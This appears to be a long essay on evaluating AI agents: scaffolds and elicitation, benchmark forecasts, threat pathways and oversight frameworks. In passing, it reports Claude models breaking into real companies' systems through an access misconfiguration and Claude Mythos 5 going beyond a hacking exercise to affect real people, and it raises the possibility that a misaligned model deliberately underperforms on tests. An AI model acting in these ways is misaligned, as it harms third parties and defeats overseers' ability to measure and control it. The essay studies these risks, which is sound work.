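METR listed reasons its numbers could be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates what OpenAI's training added. It had also chosen some groups of tasks because a similar agent could solve a few of them, which tends to inflate the differences between agents. In the other direction, METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service and left out several obvious techniques. Its tasks may also have been closer to what OpenAI had trained for than dangerous tasks would be.

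The study is decent evidence that ordinary tools did not transform a model its developer had already trained well to follow instructions. It can't set an upper limit on the improvements other people would find later, and METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". Later in 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, which outperformed GPT-4o on hard science questions. A customer could not have made that improvement to GPT-4o, though someone with the weights and enough computing power might have.

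### A forecast with two lines

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict the scores of the best agents about a year ahead. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The forecast has two steps:

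rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The first line fits a straight line to the ratings of the best-rated models at each date. The second uses the S-curve σ to turn a rating into a benchmark score. Putting the first into the second gives an S-curve in the release date, the same shape as fitting scores to dates directly would give. Using two steps allows each to use different data, which helps because nearly every leading model had a rating, while far fewer had a score on any given agent benchmark.

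Pimpale and colleagues tested six such methods on 38 older models, fitting each method to earlier releases and predicting later ones. The method above had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Another method did slightly better but needed scores on several benchmarks, which many leading models lacked. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the tests gave little evidence about how well the method would work over a year.

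Neither equation includes elicitation, so Pimpale and colleagues accounted for it by fitting the S-curve twice. For the low-elicitation line, they ran 17 models with a simple scaffold that offered a shell, Python and a file editor. For the high-elicitation line, they added the best publicly reported results, regardless of scaffold. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

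For January 2026, the low line gave 54% on this benchmark and the high line gave 87%. The gap between the lines is more useful when measured in time. The high line reached 90% around March 2026 and the low line in January 2028, so better elicitation was equivalent to about 22 months of progress in models. On Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, the dates were December 2026 and June 2027, 6 months apart.

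Pimpale and colleagues suspected that the Cybench lines were close together because few people had worked on eliciting Cybench performance. If so, the 6-month gap between the lines reflects how much elicitation work had been done by early 2025. A forecaster who treated that gap as the most that better tools could add would have been badly wrong.

### What the agents scored

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores by the end of 2025 and the median forecasts for that year from a survey of 421 people.

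| Benchmark | Low line, January 2026 | High line, January 2026 | Survey median | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. (The 1.13 comes from only five of its seven problems.)

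The high line was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which is respectable for a forecast made almost a year ahead. The low line, which assumed a simple scaffold, was much less accurate. The closest match to that scaffold is the shell-only mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results of a run with it by the benchmark's own team, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, 76.8%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between plain and well-elicited agents, but it was about 4.

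The forecast dates were wrong in the same way. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by a company that tests models, listed ten models above 90% with mini-SWE-agent on 1 September 2026, led by Claude Opus 5 with 97%. The low line did not reach 90% until January 2028, at least 16 months after the models did. The high line reached it around March 2026. The best actual score was still 80.9% in late February, so the high line was right to within about six months.

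Developers had probably moved much of the elicitation into the models. By 2026 they were training models to reason at length and to work as programming agents, so a model with a bare shell already did much of what elaborate scaffolds made models do in 2024. On the Vals AI leaderboard, commercial scaffolds did no better than the plain mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex. The effort was not equal, though, since both commercial scaffolds finished in about a quarter of the time.

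The benchmark has faults that make the last few points hard to interpret. OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that an earlier model had not solved consistently. Of these, 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Unless someone had since repaired the tests, a likely explanation is that the models had seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could recall the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Without this help, the low line would still have been far too low, but nobody can say by exactly how much.

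Even the high forecast was 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, agents reached expert level by the end of 2025, a year before the forecast's central date. The forecasts probably fell short partly because Pimpale and colleagues left out inference compute, the computation a model does while answering. Nearly all their data came from models that did not reason at length, so they warned that their estimates might be too conservative. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the same work, adds that some of the researchers believed the estimates were too conservative.

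Pimpale and colleagues estimated their uncertainty ranges by resampling past results, so the ranges could not account for a kind of improvement nearly absent from those results. The ranges also extended further after the central forecast than before it. For expert-level performance on RE-Bench, the 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### How much unused capability remains

If the gap on SWE-bench Verified has nearly closed, later tools may have little left to unlock. People who work on evaluations debated this at length in 2025, and experiments in 2026 added some evidence.

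Models may have little unused capability, because developers now train them with reinforcement learning, which should already have drawn out most of what a model can do on the kinds of task it trained on, at least for similar amounts of reasoning. Training may draw out less of a model's ability on messier work, but an evaluator can allow for that by assuming the model could do as well there as on the tasks it trained for. METR's 2024 result is consistent with this argument, since METR's work on scaffolds added less than OpenAI's training did. People who use the models every day also report failures that look like weak reasoning, such as missing a subtle bug in unfamiliar code, and it's hard to see how a better scaffold would fix those. When a long, carefully written prompt does fix one, part of the improvement comes from the person who wrote it.

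The opposite case rests largely on history. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do, and developers now move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the current one. A sceptic may not be able to think of a tool that would unlock much more, but people three years ago could not have described today's scaffolds either. An evaluator who relies on a low score is therefore betting that nobody who works on the model in the next several years will find a way to get much more out of it. METR's careful work on GPT-4, for example, did not indicate how much the training behind reasoning models would add.

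The 2026 experiments used a task that gives agents no clear signal that they have finished. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions for generating poems that a hidden judge would like, and it could ask the judge for a limited number of ratings. Without help, it often stopped with most of its ratings unused. The researchers told it that very high scores were possible, gave it general advice on searching, and handed the work to a fresh copy whenever it tried to stop. These changes together roughly doubled its score at every budget. Just telling the agent to keep working did not help much, because in most runs it replied that it had run out of ideas.

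That is a large gain from a few sentences and a restart, with no new tool. However, the researchers told the agent that a much better answer existed, and someone with a real problem often does not know whether one does. They also tested only one type of task. A more complicated scaffold, in which a manager assigned work to other agents, did not help.

Other results from 2026 suggest that how much a scaffold adds depends on the task and the starting point. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared scaffolds on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that elaborate ones added more for weaker models than for stronger ones. It also found signs that models below some level of capability could not reliably use a complex scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compiles figures in which developers' own scores exceeded the best open-source results by only 2% to 4%.

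Zhang and colleagues cite much larger gaps for recent models. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. These gaps show that an old test result may greatly understate a model's capability if the scaffold was badly suited to the task. They are weaker evidence of how much a future tool could improve on a model's performance with the best scaffold available now.

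The evidence for a small gap is therefore good for programming tasks with automatic checks, where developers have trained their models hard and competed for the top score, but much weaker for long, open-ended work. Even for well-studied tasks, some of the benefit of scaffolds may last. In mathematics, scaffolds that have a model generate and check many solutions have produced strong results with models that were already strong, and according to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, researchers do not yet understand why these scaffolds help so much.

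One good test, proposed by a participant in the 2025 debate, is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used them as well as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% in 2024, well below the 76.8% that Opus 4.5 reached with only a shell. But scaffold developers mostly switch to a newer model as soon as one appears, so nobody knows how much two more years of work would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

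### Why past trends mislead

Starace pointed out that past scores mix progress in models with progress in scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues attribute both to the models' ratings in their high trend line. Extending that line and then adding an allowance for better tools would therefore count some of the improvement twice, and a forecaster who reads the line as progress in models alone will expect too much from the next model.

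Even a single tester's methods can change partway through a series of scores. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly in February 2026 because Epoch AI had upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits at the same time. It re-ran the key models and began a new series. SWE-bench's maintainers caution that results from the first and second versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, since the second has models call the shell through a structured request instead of writing commands as text.

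Models are also learning to use particular tools during training, which makes it harder to say what a tool adds. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compared OpenAI's models in a plain terminal and in Codex:

| Model | Plain terminal | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in a plain terminal. Its familiarity with Codex is a likely reason, though Codex also differs from a terminal in other ways that could explain the gap. METR's 2026 scaffold test found no such advantage for GPT-5 in Codex, but it compared Codex with a scaffold that METR had refined for a long time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher in the plain terminal (56.7%) than in Anthropic's reported result (53.4%).

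A model released today has had no practice with a tool that does not exist yet and may use it clumsily, while next year's model may have trained with it for months. The trend line will show the newer model's score, which overstates how much the tool helps the older one. This gap is less reassuring if the older model's weights are public, because anyone with the skill and computing power can train it to use the new tool.

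Forecasters who rely on published research face a different problem, because it typically tests models well behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They could place the models from 12,668 of these on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among those, the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available to the public at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

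Those figures depend on estimated dates, because most papers do not state when they tested their models. Among the 746 papers that do and whose models have a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so the true gap for the whole literature could be between the two figures or outside them. Both figures describe the gap at the time of testing, and the models fall further behind before the paper is published and read.

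The missing details are just as serious for someone estimating the effect of tools. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, so a reader can easily mistake a small model's failure without tools for a failure of the whole technology. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how shortfalls in testing could compound. If a test falls short in nine ways, and each reduces the model's performance to 95% of what it would otherwise be, the test shows only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model could do. They acknowledge that real shortfalls are not independent, and they did not re-run any studies to see whether the conclusions would change.

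The lag can bias an estimate of a tool's gain in either direction, depending on whether the tool replaces a skill or demands one.

Finally, there have been too few large jumps to say how often they happen. Suppose a forecaster counts two in three years (an invented number) and assumes they occur at random at a steady rate. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.08 to 2.4 a year, so the chance of at least one jump next year could be anything from 8% to 91%. The count is also open to dispute. Pimpale and colleagues cite 2023 work by Schaeffer and others showing that a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another. In the ten-step example, steady progress on single steps appears as a sudden jump in whole tasks. One discovery can also raise many benchmarks together, which makes a single event look like several.

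### Which way forecasts have erred

Because tool forecasts are so uncertain, it helps to know which way AI forecasts in general have been wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

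Todd's predictions were bolder than most, but several were still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

Todd gives two main reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often a compromise between the new trend and the old one. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step in log-odds (0.71) as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81), while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Forecasters who think in percentage points will tend to miss the steep part of the curve. For the same reason, a new tool's first results are easy to dismiss if they take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding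 occasionally.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the actual figure was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The scenario therefore overestimated progress, but by less than many critics had predicted.

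On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario, the survey and the high line of Pimpale and colleagues were all too high. On Cybench, the survey and both lines were too low. This may be because by early 2025 many teams had already tuned their agents for SWE-bench Verified and made the easy improvements, while hardly anyone had done so for Cybench. Two benchmarks are too few to establish this, but if it is right, evaluators should allow for larger gains from later tools on tasks that have received little effort, as is often the case for tests of dangerous capabilities.

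Todd treats scaffolding as one of four drivers of progress, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The scores reflect all four, so they don't isolate the effect of tools. The forecasts also concern the best agent at some future date, which will usually run on a new model. They would have been too low even if new tools had added nothing to old models. Converting the gains into training compute would not separate the effect of tools from that of new models either.

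Evaluators could measure how much later tools add to a fixed model by testing old models with new tools. For example, they could run a model whose weights became public in 2024 on the same tasks with the best tools of 2024 and then with the best tools of 2026, both with and without further training on the newer tools. The tasks would have to be new to the model and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Repeating this for several models and starting years would show the typical and largest gains from two years of new tools. Those gains would be the right basis for a safety margin, though the margin could still be too small for a tool unlike any before it.

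## Judging how dangerous a toolset would be

Even a perfect forecast of what later tools will add covers only test scores. To judge danger, an evaluator also has to work out what people could do with the extra ability, what the agent might do unprompted, and how likely serious harm would then be. Two tools that raise benchmark scores equally can add very different amounts of danger.

### Harm as a chain of steps

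A threat pathway is the sequence of steps that would have to succeed for a particular harm to happen. For an attack on a company's computers, a rough pathway has four steps: finding a weakness, turning it into a working attack, getting past the defenders, and doing serious damage. Suppose an attacker with an AI agent has the following chances at each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. (All the numbers are invented.)

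| Toolset | Find a weakness | Build an attack | Get past defenders | Do damage | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tools | 90% | 2% | 60% | 50% | 0.54% |
| With a better search tool | 99% | 2% | 60% | 50% | 0.59% |
| With a tool for building attacks | 90% | 11% | 60% | 50% | 2.97% |

Each new tool adds 9 percentage points to the chance that one step succeeds. In a chain of steps, the chance of harm rises by the same ratio as the chance of success at the step that improved. The search tool therefore raises the chance of harm by a tenth, because finding a weakness was already easy, while the other tool multiplies it by 5.5, because building an attack was the bottleneck. An evaluator who compared the gains in log-odds would also miss this difference, since the search tool has the larger gain in that unit (2.4 against 1.8).

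The bottleneck depends on the attacker. A professional group that already succeeds in building attacks 60% of the time would gain little from a tool that greatly improves a beginner's chances. People can also do some steps themselves, so a tool may be dangerous even if no agent could complete the pathway alone.

The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. With the current tools, about one of 200 attempts a year would succeed. If a new tool left every percentage in the table unchanged but made attacks so cheap that people tried 2,000 times a year, about 11 would succeed. Defenders can also use new tools, and if they find and repair weaknesses first, attackers are less likely to succeed at the first step.

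An evaluator has to draw up several pathways, since attackers will take whichever is easiest and the assessment will omit any that nobody thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of that summer, rests its argument about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that its threat modelling is sufficient, which no benchmark score can support.

### What a failed attempt can establish

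Evaluators often have no successes to report on the step they care about most. Suppose an agent fails in all of 50 independent trials. The usual 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

This bound may be too high to be reassuring. At a success rate of 5.8%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. To bound the rate at 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

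Repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than attempts at different tasks. If the 50 trials were ten attempts at each of five tasks, and the agent either always or never solved each task, the upper bound would be 45%.

Even a bound from thousands of trials holds only for the tested model, toolset and budget, on tasks like those in the test. If someone adds a debugger or allows ten times as many tokens, the bound no longer applies, and more trials with the old setup will not make it apply.

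### Lower bounds, upper bounds and missed thresholds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. An agent that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with more training, a different scaffold or a new way of using the model. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. The paper's main example is the rise in GPT-4 Turbo's scores with Project Naptime's tools.

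Judging how dangerous a toolset would be is probably easier for misuse than for a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. They may have advantages such as a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or permission to fine-tune it. These advantages last only while attackers cannot get the weights, and may not be enough against a government with a large budget. A misaligned system might use abilities that no human tester had found, and might deliberately do badly on the tests.

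The usual reply is that an evaluator doesn't need a strict upper bound, because a developer can act well before the dangerous level and test again before the safety margin runs out. The margin allows for tools and methods the testers missed. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a mathematical model that helps show when this works.

In their model, danger is a single quantity, y, which rises as AI improves. Tests at each level of danger have a detection rate, r(y), and evaluators take the highest level that any test has detected as their estimate. If the true level has reached Y, the chance that the tests have still found nothing above a threshold y* is:

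chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to Y

Suppose the danger threshold is 5, AI eventually reaches 10, and the detection rate is 0.5 throughout. The chance of never noticing that AI has crossed the threshold is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If danger rises by one unit per period, tests that do catch the crossing catch it about 1.5 periods late on average. If nobody has built good tests for the most dangerous abilities, and the detection rate therefore falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%.

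A margin reduces this chance. If the developer sets its alarm at level 3 instead of 5, the same formula gives a 15% chance that the alarm never triggers. At level 8, where the tests are poor, that chance is 82%. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so these percentages are not estimates for any real testing programme.

The formula treats tests at different levels as independent chances to notice the danger. But tests that share a weak scaffold tend to fail together, so the true chance of a miss would be higher than the formula gives. Repeating those tests every month would catch improvements in the AI model but not the weakness in their shared scaffold. The margin is also harder to set for tools than the mathematical model implies, because a new tool can take a system past both the alarm level and the dangerous level on the same day. Barnett and Thiergart similarly object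 to relying on early warning signs, because one improvement in elicitation could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together.

I think margins and repeated tests answer the objection when improvement is gradual, provided that testers also keep changing the tools they test with, but not when a tool suddenly removes a bottleneck.

### From benchmark to real software

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 let outsiders compare test scores with results on real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks separately at two steps of the attack pathway: finding software flaws and building exploits. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make software do something it should not.

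Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index for exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

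The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were searching much harder than before. Some of those flaws might have turned up earlier if anyone had spent as much on an older model. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

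Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage at this step was probably that it could better judge which flaws were real and serious. Being able to build an exploit helps with this, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. An improvement at one step can therefore make another step easier, which the table of four steps doesn't show.

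Some of the benchmarks were also easier than real attacks. ExploitGym, for example, switches off standard security protections. Even so, Epoch AI thought that if such a model were widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. The danger would then depend heavily on how quickly organisations install patches, which no test of the model measures.

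### Novices in a laboratory

The gap between a model's test results and its real-world effects can be wider in biology, because someone has to do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus.

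Leading models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests. In a laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates was wide (0.24 to 2.62), and a large effect in either direction remains possible.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the group with AI than in the group without it. But on one task the models often gave wrong answers at a point where details mattered, and help with the early steps did not lead to more people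 finishing the task.

A pathway with a bottleneck would produce this pattern. An evaluator who had tested only the early steps would have found a consistent benefit and could have mistaken it for a similar rise in the chance of finishing. An evaluator could also underestimate the early help. If a later model or a specialist tool gave reliable answers at the bottleneck, the early help would matter more because more people would be reaching that point.

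The participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. During the study, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with it became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial ended in August 2025, so its participants used models that are now well out of date. They mostly asked the models questions, and the trial didn't test specialist tools or agents. It is good evidence that written tests overstated how much those models could help a beginner, but we can't infer much from it about what a beginner could do with the agents of late 2026.

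### Whether a scaffold makes a model less safe

A toolset can also change how a model behaves. In ClawsBench, the same guidance made agents both more successful and more likely to take unsafe actions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change the results of ordinary safety benchmarks. It scored 60,112 answers from six models, run directly and with three scaffolds, on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

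On average, two of the scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a group of cooperating agents, lowered the safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

Much of that drop may have come from a change in the question format. When the third scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies were answering an open question. Gringras found that this format change moved scores by 5 to 20 points on some benchmarks even without a scaffold. One model scored 90% on the bias questions with answer options and 99% without them. A reader who saw only the 7.3-point drop could wrongly conclude that the scaffold had made the models behave worse.

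The average also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each combination of model and scaffold and should not base release decisions on one combined safety score.

These benchmarks cover fairly mild failings, and the study provides little direct evidence about whether an agent would help with a serious attack. But it gives a reason to distrust a safety result that a developer got by testing the bare model and then applied to an agent.

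### What company frameworks and EU rules ask for

The leading AI companies publish frameworks describing which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. According to Barnett and Thiergart, early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks explicitly included a safety buffer. Each company would test for weaker abilities that ought to appear first, and strengthen its protections once it found them. OpenAI's framework and the next version of Anthropic's relied on the same idea implicitly.

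The 2024 and 2025 versions also covered tools. Anthropic's October 2024 policy told testers to allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of improvements in elicitation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for testing with the best scaffolds then available. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said its testers would try to equip a model with suitable scaffolding, so that they assessed the systems other people were likely to build with it.

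Tools make it hard to decide how large a buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set its buffer at a factor of six in effective training compute. Toolformer's tools helped more than a sixfold increase in compute would on some tests and didn't help at all on another, so a single toolset could use up the whole buffer for one kind of task and none of it for another.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific about tools. The version published in July 2025 asks signatories to test a model with elicitation at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage, and with scaffolds and tools similar to the ones people will use with it. Signatories must also include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. They must update their report to the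 regulator if new tools materially change what a model can do.

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Adding a tool hardly changes that number, but the European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, and the Act's criteria for doing so include the tools the model has access to.

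A threshold protects people only if crossing it has consequences, and companies can change both the threshold and the consequences. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before its August 2026 report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

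### Arguing that nothing important has changed

Evaluators rarely have time to assess a new model from scratch, but they can build on an earlier judgement, as METR did in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already concluded that further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous by making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or by letting an AI system acquire and defend the resources to run independently of humans. The new model was slightly more capable, in line with the trend, and METR saw no change in its access, design or training that mattered for either risk.

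METR then projected the time horizon six months ahead, to April 2026. It resampled its past results to get many plausible growth rates, assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR thought that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for a model to pose either danger.

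An agent cannot make a programmer ten times as fast, however quickly it works, if checking and correcting its code takes more than a tenth of the time the programmer would have needed to write it. METR found that agents usually did worse in practice than on its tests. Some could solve programming problems that take a person an hour but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

The extrapolation covered only OpenAI's models, and other companies were moving quickly. According to figures Lewis quotes, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Anthropic was reporting on the model's risks by February 2026. A worst case based on one developer's models may therefore be close to what is normal across the industry.

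The argument also depends on OpenAI's assurances to METR that it had shared any internal tools or elicitation methods known to improve performance drastically, that it had not suppressed relevant abilities, and that the model could not perform security-critical work without some human oversight. METR assumed these statements were true without checking them. If OpenAI had later connected the same model to a powerful new tool, the claim of unchanged access would no longer have held, and there would have been much less reason to rely on the earlier judgement.

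A developer can also be mistaken about what a model can access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Everyone believed the models were running in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

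Access that testers grant on purpose can also cause trouble. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in such tests. Tests without it are safer, but they don't measure what the model could do with a connection.

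### Outside reviews of a developer's case

Outside reviewers can test a developer's reasoning, within the limits of what the developer shows them. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

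Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

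Adding a tool may change little if the risk is low because safeguards work, but if the risk is low because the model cannot yet do enough harm, a tool that makes the model more capable weakens the reason for thinking it safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Anthropic provided much more non-public information for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July, and an early threshold gives no extra time if people cannot agree on whether models have crossed it.

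Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can judge for themselves. For a toolset, that would mean publishing the tools, transcripts and failures along with the conclusion, except where the details would help an attacker.

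### A worked judgement

Suppose a developer wants to offer its model with three new tools: a debugger, a program that searches large collections of code, and one that tests software automatically. An evaluator has to judge how likely a beginner with this toolset would be to carry out a damaging attack on a medium-sized company during the next six months. The evaluator uses the same four steps as before, with new invented numbers:

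| Step | Without the tools | With the tools | Range for the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness | 70% | 80% | 70% to 90% |
| Build an attack | 3% | 15% | 10% to 50% |
| Get past defenders | 10% | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Do serious damage | 40% | 40% | 20% to 80% |

The agent completed 6 of 200 attack-building test tasks without the tools and 30 with them. Chance alone would give a range of about 11% to 21% for the success rate with tools. The evaluator raises the top of that range to 50% as a safety margin for better scaffolds and for tools that may appear before the next test. Security specialists estimated the figures for the last two steps by judgement, because the simulated networks had no defenders.

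Multiplying the figures gives a chance of 0.08% per attempt without the tools and 0.48% with them, so the toolset makes success about six times as likely. The evaluator can be more confident in the sixfold increase than in either percentage, because the estimates for the last two steps are the same with and without the tools. Errors in those estimates cancel out of the ratio, as long as the tools do not help with those steps.

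The developer also needs to know the absolute chance that an attempt succeeds. Taking the lowest value at every step gives 0.04%, and taking the highest gives 11%. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the evaluator treats each range as a 90% interval and the errors as independent, the result is roughly 0.1% to 3% per attempt. At 200 attempts a year, that would mean from one successful attack every three or four years to six a year.

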